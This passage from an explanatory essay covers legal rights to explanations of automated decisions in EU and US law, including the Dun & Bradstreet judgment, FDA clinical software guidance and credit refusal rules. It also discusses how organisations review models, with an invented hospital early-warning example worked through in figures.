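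The starting date of this right is unclear in practice. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but did not postpone Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, which may limit its practical effect, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 should matter most where an employee makes the decision based on a model's output.

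### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In February 2025, the EU's highest court explained what the GDPR right requires. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment properly, and another asked the EU court what a proper explanation would contain.

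According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

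The court therefore had in mind a reader who knows her own circumstances but has no machine-learning knowledge. The loan applicant would understand "you would have passed with a debt ratio of 0.48", but it wouldn't reveal the bank's mistake. "We counted monthly repayments of £1,200 on your mortgage" would, because she knows she pays £600. The requirement to describe how a company used someone's data is the more useful part of the judgment for catching errors like this. It helps less when an applicant suspects the weights are wrong or unfair, because she would need data on other borrowers to show it.

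BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also asks in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations under Article 86 that let people challenge a decision effectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported in the summer that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### American rules for clinical software and credit

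In the United States, an explanation can determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify for this exclusion, the software has to support a health professional and can't analyse medical images, so the heat-map systems for X-rays don't qualify. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

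The current FDA guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how much of the decision the software automates and how urgent the decision is. Urgent decisions leave doctors little time for review.

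The exemption relies on professionals' domain knowledge to make up for lighter regulation. The recommended information would help a professional see that a model tested only on adults is unsuitable for a child, but it would help her less in judging whether a particular recommendation is right. The legal condition also concerns what the software is intended to enable, not how often clinicians catch its mistakes. In experiments, doctors have followed biased models and wrong answers that came with citations.

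American lenders must explain credit refusals to lay readers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

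The bank's applicant might therefore read "excessive obligations in relation to income". This is easier to understand than a table of log-odds, and faithful enough, since the debt ratio was the only feature that counted against her. But it omits the figure the bank used, so she would have to guess that the mortgage was the problem or ask to see her credit file. The European court's standard would be more useful to her.

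### How organisations divide the work

Laws mostly describe a single reader at the end of the process, but in organisations several people share the work of interpretation over several months. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, most of them data scientists, and identified three roles. "Model builders" design and test the model. "Model breakers" know enough about the domain, the product or the law to find the model's faults, but aren't necessarily experts in machine learning. "Model consumers", such as doctors or bank staff, use the results. One person can have more than one role.

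Domain experts often contribute before a model exists. A data scientist in finance described going through lists of variables with business staff and asking them what they thought drove the outcome. At one bank, data scientists and compliance staff wrote a paper explaining what each feature meant and why it shouldn't create legal problems.

Once a prototype exists, breakers help choose test cases for which they know what the model should do. Builders also show breakers which features matter most. One consultant found that the top features were usually banal and that novel patterns began to appear at the fifth or sixth. A medical doctor who worked on hospital models described meetings every three weeks where clinicians gave feedback and the team revised the model "over, and over, and over again".

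Communication was one of the main difficulties. Builders struggled to work out what their colleagues didn't know. Some also distrusted their own tools, and one said that LIME gave very different results on each run. After launch, it could take days to discover whether a strange prediction came from the model or from the software that supplied its data. A doctor might not notice a fault in that software, and an explanation of the model might not reveal it.

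The people who used the models also had their own interests. Bank representatives wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations they could act on. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors would rather know what they could change about a patient than why the model had made its prediction.

The interviewees were the researchers' contacts and people those contacts knew, and most of what they said about domain experts came from data scientists. The study is therefore useful for understanding how builders see the work, but it is poor evidence of how often breakers find serious faults. Its three roles do not include the patient or the borrower. Later projects, such as Cappuccio and colleagues' study of fishing vessels and DeGrave's work on skin lesions, divided the work in similar ways.

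### A warning system on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate within 24 hours. The example and its figures are invented. The developers have built an additive model, like the one for pneumonia. Its inputs are pulse, breathing rate, blood oxygen, laboratory results and the times when staff ordered tests, and its label is transfer to intensive care.

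Several people should review it before anyone relies on it, because each would miss faults that another could find.

| Reviewer | Can detect | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Inputs recorded after the event, chance patterns, lower accuracy on the hospital's own patients | What an unusual test time means |
| Ward nurse or laboratory manager | Zeros that stand for missing values, readings that staff enter hours late | How much these affect predictions |
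| Intensive care doctor | Curves that contradict physiology, risks that treatment has hidden, an unsuitable label | False patterns that look medically sensible |
| Independent auditor | Different error rates for different groups of patients, claims that the tests don't support | Clinical reasons for a difference |
| Patient representative | Harm from false alarms, symptoms that patients report but staff seldom record | Faults in the calculations |

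The doctor objects to using transfer to intensive care as the label. Staff transfer patients only when a bed is free, and some patients have declined intensive care, so the model would learn that some very ill patients are at low risk. The developers change the label to transfer or unexpected death, which is better but still depends partly on the supply of beds.

The data scientist then notices that a blood test ordered at three in the morning sharply raises the predicted risk. The nurse explains that staff order tests at that hour when they are already worried about a patient. The pattern is real, and it would be useful for planning how many beds the hospital will need the next day. But the software is supposed to find patients whom staff haven't noticed, and for that purpose the feature is misleading, because it makes the model look accurate for flagging patients the staff are already worried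 about. The team removes it and checks whether other features, such as the number of tests, carry the same information.

Next, the hospital runs the model for several months without showing anyone its warnings. Of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate. The model flags 40 of them and 95 others, so about 30% of its 135 warnings are right. The doctors and nurses have to decide whether the warnings are worth the interruptions. To do that, they need to know how long it takes to check a patient and what happens to other patients meanwhile, which an understanding of how the model works doesn't give them.

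A doctor using the system receives a warning that a woman's predicted risk is 37%, above the hospital's limit of 20%. The explanation starts from an average patient's risk of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and adds 0.9 for her pulse, 0.8 for her low oxygen and 0.7 for her breathing rate. The doctor sees that the oxygen sensor has slipped off the woman's finger and puts it back. The reading returns to normal, and its contribution changes from 0.8 to −0.1. This lowers the total to −1.44 and the predicted risk to 19%, just under the limit.

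The explanation was useful because it pointed to something the doctor could check immediately. The doctor can also use information the model lacks. The patient may say that her pulse is always fast, or may look grey and confused. A risk of 19% is still nearly four times the average, so the doctor shouldn't leave just because the risk is slightly under the limit. She also needs the authority to call for help when the model gives no warning.

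A doctor can't decide what to treat from the feature contributions alone. If an infection has made a patient's heart race, a drug that slows the pulse would reduce the predicted risk without curing the infection. She also can't tell from her own patients whether the model has become less accurate. If 30% of warnings are right, a doctor who sees ten of them has about a 15% chance of finding that at most one was right. If only 15% were right, that chance would be about 54%, so nearly half of doctors would see nothing unusual. Someone therefore has to collect results from the whole hospital, and staff need an easy way to report slipped sensors and warnings that made no sense.
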